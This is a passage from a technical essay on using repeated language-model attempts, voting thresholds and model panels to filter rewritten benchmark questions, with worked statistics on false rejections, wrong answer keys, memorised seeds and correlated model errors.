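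They then gave samples of the questions to two stronger models from Google. When all eight answers had matched, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the label on 95.0% of questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 96.0%. When only a majority had matched, agreement fell to 78.6% and 80.2%. These lower figures cover only the questions that a majority rule would add to the unanimous ones.

A stronger model can also be wrong, especially on a harder question, so 79% agreement does not mean that 21% of the labels are wrong. A label is more likely to be wrong when both Gemini models agree on a different answer. The published percentages imply that this happened on about 1% of the fully agreed questions and 9% of the others. Full agreement seems to select better labels here, although two models from one family may share mistakes.

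Requiring full agreement also selects easier questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 96.6% of the fully agreed questions as clear and answerable, compared with 89.4% of the majority-agreed ones. But it placed only 40.8% of the fully agreed questions in the top two of five difficulty levels, compared with 59.0% of the majority-agreed ones. Liu and colleagues, who were building training data, found little difference between small models trained on the two groups, but a saturated benchmark needs the harder questions.

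Cheng and colleagues compared two thresholds for the noise discrimination test on 50 AIME items that people had also judged. Requiring four correct verdicts out of five gave one false acceptance and three false rejections. Requiring all five gave no false acceptances but fourteen false rejections.

Avoiding one bad item therefore meant discarding eleven good ones. The binomial model predicts a similar result for a capable judge that sometimes makes mistakes. If nearly all 50 items were sound and the judge gave the right verdict 93% of the time, the looser rule would reject about two items and the stricter one about fifteen.

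A single false acceptance is too little data to estimate how often flawed items get through. Expert auditors examined 2,299 new, harder variants that had passed the automatic checks, including the judge, and initially accepted only 1,733. Another 454 passed after repair. About a quarter of the variants therefore needed more work, and there was little sign of this in the calibration on 50 items. Some of the faults may have been outside what the judge was testing, because the auditors examined each question together with its answer.

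Hao and colleagues use a much stricter rule for their variants of Putnam problems. Each of five copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, receives the original problem and solution along with the new problem and its proof. All five must accept the new version in two consecutive rounds. If any copy rejects it, the software applies a suggested correction and the count starts again. The process runs for at most fifteen rounds.

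Of 1,051 candidates, 987 passed the first two rounds and 64 went to repair. All 64 eventually passed, so the process discarded none. When the threshold is high, repairing failed candidates instead of rejecting them preserves coverage, but it also gives the judges more chances to accept a revised version that is still flawed.

Hao and colleagues calculate that a flawed variant has less than one chance in ten billion of surviving. They assume that a judge wrongly accepts a flawed variant 4% of the time and that the judges err independently. The probability of ten consecutive errors is then 0.04¹⁰, which they multiply by 14 because the errors could occur in any of 14 pairs of consecutive rounds.

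The evidence supports neither assumption. The 4% comes from an audit of 25 rejected variants, which found one wrong decision. Because the audit covered only rejections, it can't show how often judges accept flawed variants. The judges may also miss the same flaws, because all ten votes come from the same model. If o3 misses a particular flaw 90% of the time, a variant with that flaw has a 35% chance of passing the first two rounds.

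A manual audit of 10% of the accepted variants is better evidence. It found no substantive errors in what must have been about 105 variants. If the auditors would have noticed any error, the error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, which is a good result and far more believable than a rate of one in ten billion.

In **MathQ-Verify**, the models look for faults in the question itself, such as a square plot of land with an area of −325 square metres. Shen and colleagues tested several voting rules on 2,147 mathematics questions, 848 of them flawed. Precision is the share of accepted questions that are sound, and recall is the share of sound questions that the filter accepts.

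| Models that must accept | Sound questions accepted (of 1,299) | Flawed questions accepted (of 848) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 895 | 137 | 86.7% | 68.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 987 | 158 | 86.2% | 76.0% |
| 2 of 2 | 815 | 95 | 89.6% | 62.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 660 | 54 | 92.4% | 50.8% |

Shen and colleagues summarise their voting scheme as giving about 90% precision and 63% recall. Those figures come from requiring both of two models to accept a question. Requiring only two of three gives lower precision but keeps many more sound questions. Requiring unanimity among five models instead of two raises precision by less than three points and lowers recall by twelve.

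The published counts imply that the two models in the unanimous pair individually accepted 137 and 166 flawed questions, or 16% and 20% of all flawed questions. If their errors were unrelated, both would have accepted about 27 of these questions, but both accepted 95. Using different models does not make their votes independent, because some flaws are hard for all of them to notice.

These precision figures also depend on the share of questions that were flawed before filtering, which was 39% in this test. If the pair made errors at the same rates on a batch in which only 10% were flawed, about 2% of the accepted questions would be flawed. A developer therefore can't compare two filters' precision without knowing what share of each filter's input was flawed.

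### Cost and stopping early

Repeated arbitration requires *K* full attempts per candidate, including candidates the developer later discards. If Cheng and colleagues used five attempts, filtering their estimated 1,025 to 1,245 candidates took about 5,100 to 6,200 attempts. At an assumed ten cents each, that would be about $500 to $600, compared with an estimated $43,000 for two expert checks of every surviving variant. For a set the size of GPQA Diamond, cost is not a strong reason to prefer five attempts over eleven.

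The number of attempts matters more for large training sets. WildSci contains 56,000 questions, so eight answers to each make 448,000, not counting answers to questions that its filters removed. The Putnam procedure needs at least ten judgments per accepted variant and can use up to 75.

With a strict threshold, the developer must also write and test more candidates to get the same number of variants. In the assumed batch of 1,000, the majority rule takes 5.4 attempts for each variant kept, and unanimity takes 11.7.

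A developer can reduce both figures by stopping once the remaining attempts cannot change the outcome. With a threshold of three out of five, that happens at the third match or the third miss. Every candidate gets the same decision as before, but the assumed batch needs about 3.5 attempts per candidate on average instead of five. Variants with *p* = 0.5 take the longest to settle, with an average of 4.1 attempts.

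Under unanimity, the developer can stop at the first miss, which reduces the average to about 3.6 attempts per candidate. So few candidates pass that each variant kept still takes 8.4 attempts, compared with 3.7 under the majority rule. The developer can save both time and money by running the first three attempts of a majority vote in parallel and making a fourth or fifth only if those three disagree.

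Stopping early loses some information. If the lithium question has *p* = 0.6, the model chooses sodium in all of the first three attempts 22% of the time, and a developer who stops there sees no sign of a second correct option. The model chooses sodium in all five attempts 8% of the time. Anyone who plans to read the dissenting answers, not just count the matching ones, should run the full set.

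## What it means when the attempts disagree

Cheng and colleagues reject a variant when the evaluator answers it inconsistently, because "this signals ambiguity or augmentation failure". The rewriting did make some rejected variants unclear or damage them in some other way, but an evaluator can also answer a good question inconsistently.

### Six causes

Of the causes in this table, only a lost condition and a second correct option are faults in the variant. The others can lead the filter to remove sound questions.

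| Cause | What the attempts tend to look like |
|---|---|
| The rewriting lost a condition | A split between the options that now fit, or scatter if none does |
| Two options are correct | A split between them |
| The question is too hard for the evaluator | Scatter, a split, or the same wrong answer every time |
| Sampling noise | A few more misses than usual |
| Software misread the answers | Unreadable replies, or votes for the wrong option |
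| The evaluator refused | Some or all attempts without an answer |

Lost conditions are a familiar problem in older benchmarks. In MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, Truong and colleagues found items that relied on an earlier question in the original exam and items that had lost their correct option when someone cut five options to four. A model that shortens a long GPQA question can also drop a necessary detail.

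A second correct option is a particular risk when a model writes the distractors. In MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a language model wrote the additional distractors. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice questions, reports that the share of questions with a correct option marked as wrong rose from 10% to 22%. This 12-point rise is close to the 15-point gap between Cheng and colleagues' acceptance rates for paraphrases and distractor modifications. The match may be a coincidence, because MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question and each added option is another chance of a mistake.

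Grading errors can outnumber faulty questions. Truong and colleagues examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found something wrong with about 30 of them. Grading was the problem in 93% of those cases. For example, the software marked $7.00 as wrong because the answer key was $7. Multiple-choice answers are easier to grade, but a developer should still read the raw replies for a few dozen rejected variants before blaming the questions.

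Refusals mostly affect biology. Developers train models to decline questions that might help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and a sound question about viral genetics can look like one. If the evaluator refuses twice and makes one mistake, the variant fails a three-out-of-five rule. Over a batch, the filter could remove many of the questions on a topic. Software should record refusals separately from wrong answers, so the benchmark's developer can send those variants to another evaluator or to an expert.

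### Scattered, split and stable answers

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) used disagreement among several models to clean up fifteen older benchmarks. They expected models to disagree with the answer key when the key was wrong, and with one another when the question was badly written. These expectations are a useful starting point for repeated attempts by one model too, but those attempts share all of the model's gaps in knowledge, so they give less information than answers from several models.

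If the evaluator answers the octyne question five times and its answers are spread across all four options, it probably has no good basis for choosing. The rewriting may have removed something essential, such as the name of the starting compound, or the chemistry may be too hard for the evaluator.

A split between two options suggests that there is some reason to choose each. The paraphrase that lost the word "trans" could split the votes between sodium and Lindlar's catalyst, and the variant with lithium could split them between sodium and lithium. But a sound question with one very good distractor could produce the same split. The evaluator's reasoning may show whether the question is flawed or the distractor is just convincing.

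If all five attempts return the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is probably wrong. This would happen if the rewriting changed "trans" to "cis" and left the old key in place. The evaluator could also be making the same mistake each time.

*From Small to Large* (2026) reports how often the answer key is faulty when models consistently give a different answer. The study gave twelve models medical questions, and an auditor then judged 612 of the keys without seeing the models' answers. On 94 of these questions, all twelve models disagreed with the key and at least eight gave the same answer. The auditor found a fault in 59 of the 94 (63%), and in 45 its own answer matched the models' shared one. It found faults in 66 of the other 518 questions (13%).

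The auditor was a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, so it may share misconceptions with the twelve models it was checking. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewers took multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly and checked them by hand against the original exam materials. They confirmed two wrong answer keys among 73 questions. The other questions with very low scores were hard, needed an image, or referred to another question that the models had not seen.

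Wrong keys also seem to be much rarer than badly written questions. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned fourteen text benchmarks containing 3,062 questions in total. They removed 310 questions as badly written and corrected the keys of 26. Most of the 310 came from reading-comprehension sets, where many answers can be acceptable, but the ratio is still about twelve to one without those sets. For variants, the ratio will depend on the type of change, because a paraphrase keeps a key that experts have checked, while a substitution may need a new one.

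### How many rejections the evaluator could cause by itself

Fourteen of the sixteen tested models averaged between 76% and 87% on the unchanged questions. If the evaluator was about as strong as these models, its own mistakes could explain the 15% of paraphrases that failed.

This is an inference, because Cheng and colleagues do not name the evaluator. It also depends on whether the evaluator's mistakes are spread evenly across the questions or occur mostly on a few hard ones. The next table shows the share of sound, unchanged questions that would fail a three-out-of-five rule under three assumptions.

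| Evaluator's average accuracy | Same chance on every question | Always right or always wrong | Always right or guessing among four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76.1% | 9% | 24% | 29% |
| 81.9% | 4% | 18% | 22% |
| 86.7% | 2% | 13% | 16% |

The "same chance" column is the least realistic because some graduate-level questions are harder than others. In the other two columns, the evaluator's own failures account for nearly all of the 15% or exceed it.

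A result from mathematics supports the same conclusion. When Cheng and colleagues made variants of Beyond-AIME problems, a separate check for contradictory conditions and ambiguous wording rejected only 3.1% of candidates. Science questions may be easier to damage than mathematics problems, and the check may have missed some faults. Still, if rewriting made only about 3% of the paraphrases ambiguous, most of the rejected ones were sound.

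With a stronger evaluator, the same 15% rejection rate for paraphrases could be good evidence that the rewriting damaged the questions. The top model on the Vals AI list scored 95.45%, so if it guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, it would reject about 5% of the unchanged questions.

### Running the same attempts on the seed

The developer could replace most of this guesswork with a control by running the same evaluator on each seed, with the same settings, *K* and threshold, and comparing the results with those for the variants.

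| Seed | Variant | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The rewriting damaged the question or made it harder |
| Fails | Fails | The evaluator can't answer this question in either form |
| Fails | Passes | The rewriting made the question easier, or the result is chance |
| Passes | Passes | No sign of damage |

If 15% of the paraphrases fail and 14% of the seeds fail, the rewriting accounts for about one percentage point of the paraphrases' failure rate. If only 3% of the seeds fail, it accounts for about twelve. For an accurate comparison, a seed with six candidate variants should count six times. With five attempts per question, running the control on all of GPQA Diamond takes 990 attempts and costs about $100 at the ten cents per attempt assumed earlier.

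The control is much more reliable for a batch than for a single variant. Suppose the seed gets five matches out of five and the variant gets two. Even if the rewriting had changed nothing, seven matches spread at random over the ten attempts would include all five seed attempts about 8% of the time. A developer needs more attempts to judge one variant, perhaps twenty on each version.

Leakage can also distort the comparison. GPQA has been public since 2023, so the evaluator may have memorised some seeds during training. It would then answer the seed correctly every time but answer a sound variant inconsistently, which would look like damage from the rewriting. The seed's other variants are a second control, since the evaluator is less likely to have memorised their wording. Cheng and colleagues must have generated about five or six candidates per seed. If four paraphrases of a question pass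 and the fifth does not, the fifth is worth checking.

Neither control can distinguish a distractor that is correct from one that is tempting but wrong. In both cases the seed passes and the variant fails, so someone who knows the subject has to check the new option.

### The judge's rejections in mathematics

Cheng and colleagues had the same problem with the judge that checks their harder mathematics variants. The judge rejected 44.0% of the candidates that a program had already accepted. People examined 50 of these rejections and found that some of the variants were sound but too hard for the judge.

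Cheng and colleagues do not report how many of the 50 were sound, so the 44.0% rejection rate is hard to interpret. If the judge rejects every faulty candidate and 6% of the sound ones, then about 40% of all candidates were faulty and fewer than one rejection in ten was a mistake. If it still rejects every faulty candidate but also 20% of the sound ones, then 30% of candidates were faulty and nearly a third of the rejections were mistakes. The judge wrongly rejected three of 50 items in the calibration on ordinary AIME variants, but its error rate is probably higher on problems written to be difficult.

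### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

Researchers who study hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, have developed ways to measure how much a model's answers vary. The best known is semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. They ask a model the same question several times and group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The entropy is then

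*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. If all the answers mean the same thing, *H* is 0. If they are spread evenly over four meanings, *H* is 2 bits. Farquhar and colleagues found that high entropy helps to identify questions on which a model is making up its answer. They did not design the measure to detect errors that a model repeats every time.

Entropy is easy to calculate for a multiple-choice question because the answers are already grouped by option. Five votes divided 2, 1, 1 and 1 have an entropy of about 1.92 bits, while a 3 to 2 split has about 0.97. Entropy therefore distinguishes votes scattered across several options from votes split between two. But the lithium question and a sound question with one tempting distractor can both produce a 3 to 2 split, and their entropy is then the same.

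Better measures of the same kind are unlikely to solve this problem. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025), Tim Tomov and colleagues tested a range of uncertainty measures to see how well they estimated what a model did not know. The measures worked well on questions with one correct answer but did little better than chance on ambiguous ones, because even a well-informed model should vary its answers when several are correct. A developer who filters variants has the reverse problem of looking for ambiguity when the model's ignorance can also make its answers vary.

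Some models also give access to the probability of each option, so a developer can measure a split directly instead of estimating it from five attempts, though this does not identify the cause of the split. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) uses these probabilities to find suspicious questions, including ones that ask about all cases when the keyed answer covers only some. There is little evidence yet of how well this works, because only nine of the 373 questions used to check it against expert labels were flawed.

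To find the cause, the developer has to change something and see how the answers change. One approach, which Bairu Hou and colleagues proposed in 2023, is to have a model write several clarified versions of the question and then answer each one. For the paraphrase that lost "trans", one clarification would specify *trans*-4-octene and another *cis*-4-octene. If the evaluator always answers sodium to the first and Lindlar's catalyst to the second, it can do the chemistry and the wording caused the disagreement. If its answers to both still vary, it probably can't do the chemistry. This would not help with the lithium variant, which is clearly worded but has two correct options.

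Another approach is to compare the answers of stronger and weaker models. Truong and colleagues assume that a benchmark measures a single ability, so models that do well on the rest of the benchmark should also do better on each question. A hard but sound question fits this pattern, because the strongest models solve it and the weakest do not. Truong and colleagues flag a question for review if stronger models do no better on it than weaker ones, or do worse.

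The same idea applies to the splits. Stronger evaluators should converge on the key when a sound question has a tempting distractor, but they have no reason to converge on the lithium question, since both answers are right. This comparison needs a range of models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. A handful of evaluators of different strengths would give a developer some evidence, but the strongest ones might all choose the same distractor.

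### What audits of existing benchmarks found

Audits of published benchmarks are the best evidence of how often suspicious answers indicate faulty questions, because in some of them people checked the questions afterwards. Truong and colleagues gave reviewers the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. The reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 (84%) for one benchmark and in fewer for each of the others. They included two licensed medical professionals for the medical questions and a native speaker for a Thai exam.

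Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question that at least one model had missed, which is closer to what a filter does when it rejects a variant. Faulty questions caused 77% of the models' apparent errors in SVAMP (a set of elementary word problems), 48% in GSM8K, and only 5% in MMLU's high-school mathematics questions. On the MMLU questions, the models averaged 20.5 apparent errors each, and about 19.5 were real mistakes.

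How strongly a miss suggests a faulty question depends largely on how hard the questions are for the model. A miss is good evidence of a fault if the model can solve nearly everything in the set, but weak evidence if it often gets sound questions wrong. For example, a miss is weak evidence from an evaluator that gets 80% of GPQA Diamond right, and stronger evidence from one that gets 95% right.

*Jais 3* (2026) reports a larger audit of fifteen benchmark sets used to test an Arabic-language model. The developers collected the questions that at least one strong model had missed, and judges then looked for a fault in the question, the options or the answer key. The audit removed 3,634 of 69,168 items (5.3%), with the share ranging from 0.6% to 18.2% by set. Having more than one correct option accounted for 12% of the issues, having no correct option for 9% and missing context for 7%.

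| Audit | Questions selected for checking | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | The 50 most suspicious per benchmark | Mostly subject experts | Up to 84% faulty |
| Vendrow and colleagues | Any that one or more models missed | The researchers | 336 of 3,062 text questions removed or relabelled |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | Any that at most one model got right | The researchers | 2 wrong keys among 73 questions |
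| *From Small to Large* | Mostly disagreements and shared misses | A language model | 125 of 612 flagged |
| *Jais 3* | Any that one or more strong models missed | Judges | 3,634 of 69,168 items removed |

These rates are not directly comparable because Truong and colleagues counted faults among only the most suspicious questions, while Vendrow and colleagues counted them among all the questions in their samples.

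The evidence for GPQA itself is thinner. Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* is an unsigned summary of an audit of GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro. It reports that up to 12% of questions were broken and that top models score around 98% on the cleaned versions. It mentions no review by subject experts. It also attributes an apparent ceiling of 92% to 93% on GPQA Diamond to faulty questions, but models have since passed 95% on the original questions. The 12% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for the Diamond seeds.

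### What to do with a rejected variant

To keep the hard but sound questions among the rejected variants, a developer has to find out why each variant failed. Misread answers and refusals are the easiest causes to check, so the developer should start with those.

Running the filter again is a bad idea because it gives flawed variants more chances to pass. A flawed variant with a 0.3 chance of matching on each attempt passes a three-out-of-five vote only 16% of the time, but if the developer runs five separate votes and keeps any variant that passes once, it gets through 59% of the time. If more attempts are needed, the developer should decide how many in advance and count all of them together.

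The pattern of answers can guide repairs. If the rewriting dropped a condition, the developer can restore it from the seed. If a second option is also correct, the developer needs to replace it. When the evaluator keeps giving the same answer and it differs from the key, an expert should review the question and correct the key if the evaluator was right. Vendrow and colleagues similarly corrected wrong keys but removed badly written questions, because many had no simple fix. Variants are easier to repair than most old questions because the developer can compare them with the seed.

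Some developers skip the diagnosis and have people inspect every question. For *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues selected university-level science problems from SciBench, an existing benchmark. They checked these by hand and removed any with wrong answers or incomplete statements, which left 107. Checking by hand is manageable for about a hundred problems but laborious for a thousand GPQA variants.

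Reviewing a sample of the rejections costs much less. If two experts each spend fifteen minutes on each of 50 rejected variants, the work takes 25 hours and costs about $2,500 at GPQA's rates. If they find 20 of the 50 sound, the developer can estimate that between roughly 26% and 54% of all rejections were mistakes. The experts should also review some accepted variants without knowing which are which, because otherwise they may look harder for faults in the rejected ones. The medical audit did this by mixing the suspicious questions with 60 that every model had solved.

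If the experts approve a variant that the evaluator could not answer, the failure helps show how difficult the variant is. *XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tests models in multi-turn conversations about science, uses model performance in this way. It gives each turn a difficulty score between 0 and 1, based partly on how three fixed pilot models perform and partly on the complexity of the text, and validates the scores with human checks. A developer could likewise return an approved variant to the benchmark with a difficulty label. Using several models to set the label, as *XDomainBench* does, makes it depend less on the gaps in any one evaluator's knowledge.

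## When the attempts agree and the answer key is wrong

If someone asks one chemist the same question on five different days, five identical answers show that she has settled on an answer, but they don't add a second opinion. Repeated arbitration has the same limitation because every attempt uses the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which reflect the same training text, including its errors. A fresh context stops one attempt from copying another, but it can't remove a mistake that the model brings to every attempt. So the steady errors in the earlier batch of 1,000 variants could survive even a unanimous vote.

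Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, asked three small models 600 four-option questions, three times each. The models repeated their answer all three times on more than 99% of the questions, but their accuracy was 65% to 79%. The least accurate, Gemma3-4B, must have given the same wrong answer three times on about a third of the questions. The repetition is unsurprising, since the models replied with a single letter at a temperature of zero.

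In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Hexiang Tan and colleagues used random sampling to study the problem. They call an error self-consistent if a model gives the same wrong response across repeated samples. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but they made self-consistent errors at least as often as smaller models did. Tan and colleagues tested four types of error detection, and all four did badly on self-consistent errors.

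A stronger evaluator can make fewer mistakes, but repeated attempts can miss a larger share of them. Suppose, hypothetically, that a small model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and consistently repeats the same wrong answer on 5 of them. A larger model gets only 8 wrong but also repeats the same wrong answer on 5. Repeated attempts can then expose 15 of the small model's 20 errors but only 3 of the larger model's 8.

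A variant with a wrong key passes only if the repeated answer also matches that key. This can happen if the same mistake produced both the key and the answer, if the evaluator has memorized the seed's answer, or if the options hint at which one is keyed.

### The same mistake in the key and in the answers

The risk is greatest when a substitution changes the answer and the evaluator writes the new key, because the evaluator can put a mistaken answer in the key and then return the same answer five times.

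In *SAGE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write medical questions for training other models. They keep a question if its label matches the most common of three further answers. They warn that if the model has a systematic gap in its knowledge, the repeated answers may converge on the same error and the question may pass the filter with a wrong label.

One of their examples shows what such a question looks like, although they do not say whether it passed a vote. It came from the method of Yu and colleagues, whose filter also compares a target with repeated answers. A patient wakes with sharp pain in one hand, and the solver must say which nerve fibres are involved. The keyed answer is C fibres, but sharp pain travels along A-delta fibres, which are not among the options. The model picks C fibres even though its own explanation describes them as carrying slow,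 dull, aching pain. A filter that counts only final answers would miss this contradiction.

Li and colleagues respond by giving the model facts before it writes anything. For some questions, the model receives an official definition from MeSH, a controlled vocabulary of medical terms. They combined this approach with the consistency vote and compared it to an alternative in which the small model checked finished questions against the definitions. Models trained on the first set of questions averaged 68.1% on five medical benchmarks, and those trained on the second averaged 64.5%.

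This comparison provides little evidence about the vote itself, because Li and colleagues measured the trained models' accuracy and did not count wrong labels. More than half of the gap also comes from one benchmark, PubMedQA. Still, the comparison suggests that a small model judges its own facts poorly even when it has a reference. For GPQA variants, a developer could similarly give the rewriting model the explanation that the seed question's author wrote, which may prevent some errors that no later vote would catch.

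Voting can also make a systematic error more frequent. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, asked three models to check worked solutions of simple equations such as 4*x* + 7 = 2*x* − 5. The models rejected 76% to 85% of the valid solutions that took an unusual route, such as first doubling both sides, apparently because they treated an unfamiliar step as a mistake.

Mazdarani and Toxtli then compared a single answer with a majority vote over seven. The table gives the accuracy of two of the models on 1,080 unusual solutions, some valid and some not.

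| Judgment | GPT-OSS 20B, one answer | GPT-OSS 20B, vote of seven | Qwen3-14B, one answer | Qwen3-14B, vote of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | 76.3% | 32.0% | 71.7% | 34.4% |
| Is every step valid? | 54.1% | 31.1% | 52.7% | 53.6% |
| Which step is the first error? | 24.1% | 35.1% | 14.4% | 30.1% |

Voting can amplify a shared mistake, but it cannot explain all of the fall in the first row. When a vote of seven is wrong, at most three of the seven answers are right. If GPT-OSS's vote was right on 32% of the solutions, at most about 61% of the answers in those votes were right, compared with 76.3% of the single answers. The single answers came from deterministic decoding and the voted ones from sampling at temperature 0.3. That change must account for at least 15 of the 44 points lost. The vote may have caused the rest, but the published figures don't separate the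 two effects.

A developer can estimate the risk from the control run on the seeds. Experts checked the seeds' keys, so when all five attempts return the same wrong option, the evaluator has probably repeated one mistake five times. If this happens on 6 of the 198 seeds (3%) and the same model writes the keys for similar new questions, perhaps 3% of those keys will be wrong and still pass. The estimate is rough because substitutions may be harder than their seeds and the evaluator may have memorised some seeds.

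Asking for the same fact in another form also helps. For the octyne question, the developer could ask what sodium in liquid ammonia does to 4-octyne, without listing any products. An evaluator that merely associates the reagent with the question may then answer wrongly. If the evaluator has thoroughly learned a mistaken fact, though, it will give the same wrong answer to both forms, and the developer will need a textbook or an expert to find the error.

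### A remembered answer to the old question

If an evaluator has memorised a seed question and recalls the answer key when it reads a variant, its answers no longer show whether the variant is sound.

The filter can accept three of the flawed octyne variants: the paraphrase without "trans", the variant with lithium as an option, and the one that asks for the *cis* form but keeps the old key. An evaluator that works from the text will usually give at least some answers that differ from the key. But an evaluator that recognises the seed question and recalls its answer, sodium in liquid ammonia, will give that answer every time, and the filter will accept all three variants.

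Recall has the opposite effect if the developer changed "trans" to "cis" and updated the key correctly. The evaluator still answers sodium, which no longer matches the key, so the filter discards a valid variant.

Models can carry features of an old problem into a new one. Cheng and colleagues traced one such failure in DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking, which had solved an AIME problem about placing chips on a five-by-five grid. A variant of the problem had one row and two columns, but the model solved it for a two-by-two grid, as if the grid still had to be square. The variant was much smaller than the original, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the error.

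Kaixuan Huang and colleagues tested this more systematically in *MATH-Perturb* (2025). They took 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and changed each one slightly so that the original method no longer worked. Accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and 12.9 for a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of the changed problems were harder, but the models also applied methods they had learned without checking whether those methods still worked.

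These are old models, and both examples involve a remembered method more than a remembered answer. A medical study is closer to the multiple-choice case. Suhana Bedi and colleagues (2025, *JAMA Network Open*) replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers", which became the right choice. Accuracy fell for the models they tested, which suggests that they had relied partly on recognising a familiar option. Some of the drop may have occurred because rejecting every specific option is a different task from finding the right one.

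To test an evaluator for recall, a developer can have an expert edit a seed question so that one of the existing distractors becomes correct, then run the evaluator on both versions. For example, changing "trans" to "cis" makes Lindlar's catalyst the correct answer. If the evaluator answers both versions correctly, it has taken the change into account. If it gives the seed's answer to both, it may be reproducing a memorized answer or failing to process the edit, and either would make it unreliable as a filter.

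Thirty such pairs would be affordable. If two experts each spend fifteen minutes on every pair, the work takes 15 hours and costs about $1,500 at GPQA's rates. If the evaluator switches correctly on all thirty, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails to switch on fewer than about 10% of similar questions. The edits should be small, because a heavily rewritten question may no longer lead the model to recall the seed.

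### Options that point to the key

A solver can sometimes find the keyed option without understanding the question. Suppose a model rewrites the octyne options as follows:

- Sodium in liquid ammonia
- Sodium in hexane
- Potassium bromide in liquid ammonia
- Hydrogen with Lindlar's catalyst

The first option shares sodium with the second and liquid ammonia with the third, and it is the only option that overlaps with two others. Someone who knows how people write distractors would correctly guess, without using any chemistry, that the author started from the first option and altered one part at a time.

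This makes the filter insensitive to damage in the question's text. If the rewriting drops "trans", or even the name of the starting compound, an evaluator that relies on the options will still return the keyed answer. Model-written distractors may be especially risky, since the model already has the correct answer when it writes them and may reuse the same few patterns.

Nishant Balepur, Abhilasha Ravichander and Rachel Rudinger measured the effect in *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) by giving four models only the options. In 11 of 12 cases across three multiple-choice benchmarks, the models beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer position, by up to 33 points. Memorisation alone did not seem to explain the result. The models used relationships among the options and could sometimes infer the missing question. From the original octyne options, for instance, a chemist could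 guess that the question was about reducing an alkyne, which would leave two or three plausible answers.

A developer can run the same test on variants by giving the evaluator only the options of one variant per seed. Guessing should then score about 25%, with a standard error of about 3 points. A score of 40% would be a clear warning, but it would not prove that the evaluator relies on the options when it is also given the question. Recall of the seeds could also raise the score.

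For a more direct test, the developer can remove an essential condition from, say, fifty seed questions, so that none has a single defensible answer, and run them through the filter with their old answer keys. If twenty pass, the filter misses about 40% of faults of this kind. This measures the error that matters to the developer, though it doesn't show whether memory or the answer options let the questions through.

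In open-ended answering, the evaluator sees the question without the options and writes its own answer, which the developer compares with the key. In *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), three models answered 100 questions about maternity and infant care with and without options. All three did better with options, and they got many questions right only when they had them. The models are now obsolete, but the comparison is easy to repeat with a current model.

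Nikhil Chandak and colleagues applied the idea to GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). A model answered each question without seeing the answer options, and a second model decided whether the response matched the reference answer. The second model's decisions agreed with human grading about as well as human graders agreed with one another, while multiple-choice scoring agreed with human grading much less well.

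Open-ended attempts can also reveal a second correct answer. An evaluator asked how to turn 4-octyne into *trans*-4-octene might answer sodium in one attempt and lithium in another, a sign that the developer shouldn't use lithium as a distractor. But some questions make no sense without their options, such as those that ask which of four statements is false. The developer has to rely on the options-only and damaged-question tests for these.

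### Panels from different developers

A second model can help catch mistakes that the first repeats across its attempts. Tan and colleagues found that these self-consistent errors often differ between models, and they detected more of them when they added information from a second model's internal activity. How much the second model helps depends on how often the two make the same mistake.

Models choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If wrong answers to a four-option question were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the figure would be 33%. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common, but the larger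 and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy, because two models that are both 95% accurate will agree on most questions simply by being right. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes. This is a problem for filtering graduate-level questions, because only capable models can answer them.

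Nee and colleagues give a rough way to express what a panel is worth. Among seven older models of very different strengths, the correlation between errors averaged 0.285, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means that the models always miss the same questions. For *N* models with average correlation *r*, the effective number of independent models is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

For the seven models, this gives 2.58. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones. The formula describes how much averaging reduces random variation, so it doesn't give the chance that a particular wrong key passes.

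The most common answer among these models was right on 88.6% of the 555 questions, counting ties as errors, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 95.3% on its own. Adding weaker models to a panel can therefore make its most common answer less accurate.

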